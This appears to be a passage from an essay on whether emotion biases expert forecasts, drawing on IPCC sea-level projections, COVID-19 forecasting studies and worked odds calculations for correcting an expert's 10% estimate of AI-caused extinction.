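Their main evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its 2001 report, the panel predicted that the sea would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. But in its first report, the panel predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred, and its later temperature predictions were roughly right.

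The 2007 report shows how caution can lower an estimate. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models had simulated, and the authors could not reliably predict how its flow would change. They assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, and projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

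Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster ice flow has a one in four chance of adding 100 centimetres to sea level, and that other processes will add 40. The expected rise is 65 centimetres. A committee that leaves out the faster ice flow because it can't model it will report 40, and may think it has been careful. Several scientists who wrote the real report said they had made the best judgment they could at the time. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that we can't yet know whether the projection was too low.

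It is less clear that feeling was responsible. Brysse and colleagues interviewed scientists who feared, with reason, being accused of crying wolf. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of causing panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". If fear of such humiliation leads a scientist to lower her estimate, feeling has influenced the estimate, even if she states it calmly.

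But she might lower only the figure she publishes. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the panel's reports. In that case, their beliefs hadn't changed. Brysse and colleagues also suggest that restraint may be stronger in groups that have to agree on a report than among scientists working alone, so it may have less effect on surveys that ask AI researchers individually.

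### Forecasts of COVID-19

Few studies have compared experts' and laypeople's forecasts of a frightening event with what happened. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year.

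| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

The last three outcomes are themselves estimates, because nobody knows exactly how many people caught the virus.

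The experts were more accurate than the public on all four questions, a clearer advantage than the life insurance underwriters had over students, but they were still overconfident. For each question, participants gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer, so well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three of the four outcomes. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the public's 0.5. The quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test averaged 0.7, so skill with numbers helped only a little.

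Dread doesn't easily explain the public's errors. People thought the virus's fatality rate was several times higher than it was, but they also expected far too few deaths. If fear had simply raised all their estimates, they should have overestimated the death toll too. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the fatality-rate questions because they had seen early estimates. That would also explain why expertise helped much less with the death toll, which nobody could look up. The median expert's forecast of deaths was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the median layperson's by 3.8. For the worldwide fatality rate, the factors were 2 and 9.

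The study doesn't report how worried anyone was, so we can't tell whether frightened people made worse forecasts or better ones. Since most people expected too few deaths, fear would have made their estimates more accurate if it raised them moderately. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, also found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people but that both groups underestimated the scale of the pandemic.

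Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which four of the seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

Mathematical models have no feelings, so comparing their forecasts with people's gives a rough idea of whether feeling makes forecasts less accurate. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three such comparisons for influenza and COVID-19. In all three, people tended to predict the number of cases better than the models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, however, a combination of models predicted deaths better than people did. People and models differ in many ways besides feeling, but these results give little support to the idea that removing feeling always improves a forecast.

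### From AI benchmarks to extinction

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, suggested that the median expert was also substantially underestimating progress in AI. This does not necessarily mean that experts' extinction figures are too low.

Anna's three-step calculation shows why that doesn't follow. If faster progress means her estimate of the chance that someone builds the dangerous technology should be 80% instead of 50%, her answer rises from 10% to 16%. But if the same progress also gives researchers better tools for regaining control, and cuts their chance of failing from 50% to 25%, her answer falls to 8%. Benchmark results can therefore show that she was wrong about the first step without showing whether her final answer should be higher or lower.

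Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores is also weak evidence about the influence of feeling. Predicting a test score stirs little emotion, and a forecaster can often start by extrapolating from earlier scores. Someone who does this very well may still be swayed by fear when asked about human extinction, where there is no trend to extrapolate. COVID-19 was a better test because it was frightening, but forecasters could learn from earlier epidemics and a daily count of deaths.

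A good record may not show that a forecaster can estimate small probabilities accurately. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening this year. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If none does, a forecaster who put each chance ten times too low, at 0.1%, will score slightly better than one who correctly said 1%.

### Correcting a 10% estimate

If we suspect that feeling influenced an estimate, we might try to correct it. Suppose a researcher says that extinction has a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9 (it happens in one case for every nine in which it doesn't). If fear doubled those odds, she would otherwise have said 1 to 18, or about 5%. If fondness for AI halved them, she would otherwise have said 2 to 9, or about 18%.

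| Change in the odds due to feeling | Corrected figure if feeling raised them | Corrected figure if feeling lowered them |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| By a factor of 2 | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| By a factor of 5 | 2.2% | 35.7% |

So we can't correct her figure without knowing both the direction and the size of the effect. If we thought feeling was equally likely to have doubled or halved the odds, the two corrected figures would average 11.7%, close to her original 10%. We would have to be at least 63% confident that feeling had doubled the odds rather than halved them before the average fell below 10%.

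The experiments on affect don't provide these numbers. The reading experiments measured changes on a ten-point scale of risk, and an average effect would be a poor guide to how much feeling changes one researcher's estimate. She may also be worried only because her estimate is high, in which case the estimate needs no correction for feeling.

Even a perfect correction would show only what she would have said if she had felt differently, which might be further from the truth. Suppose she would calmly have said 5%, but only because she had overlooked a way AI could cause extinction, and would have said 10% if she had known about it. If fear raised her answer to 10%, it happened to offset her oversight, and correcting for the fear would bring the mistake back.
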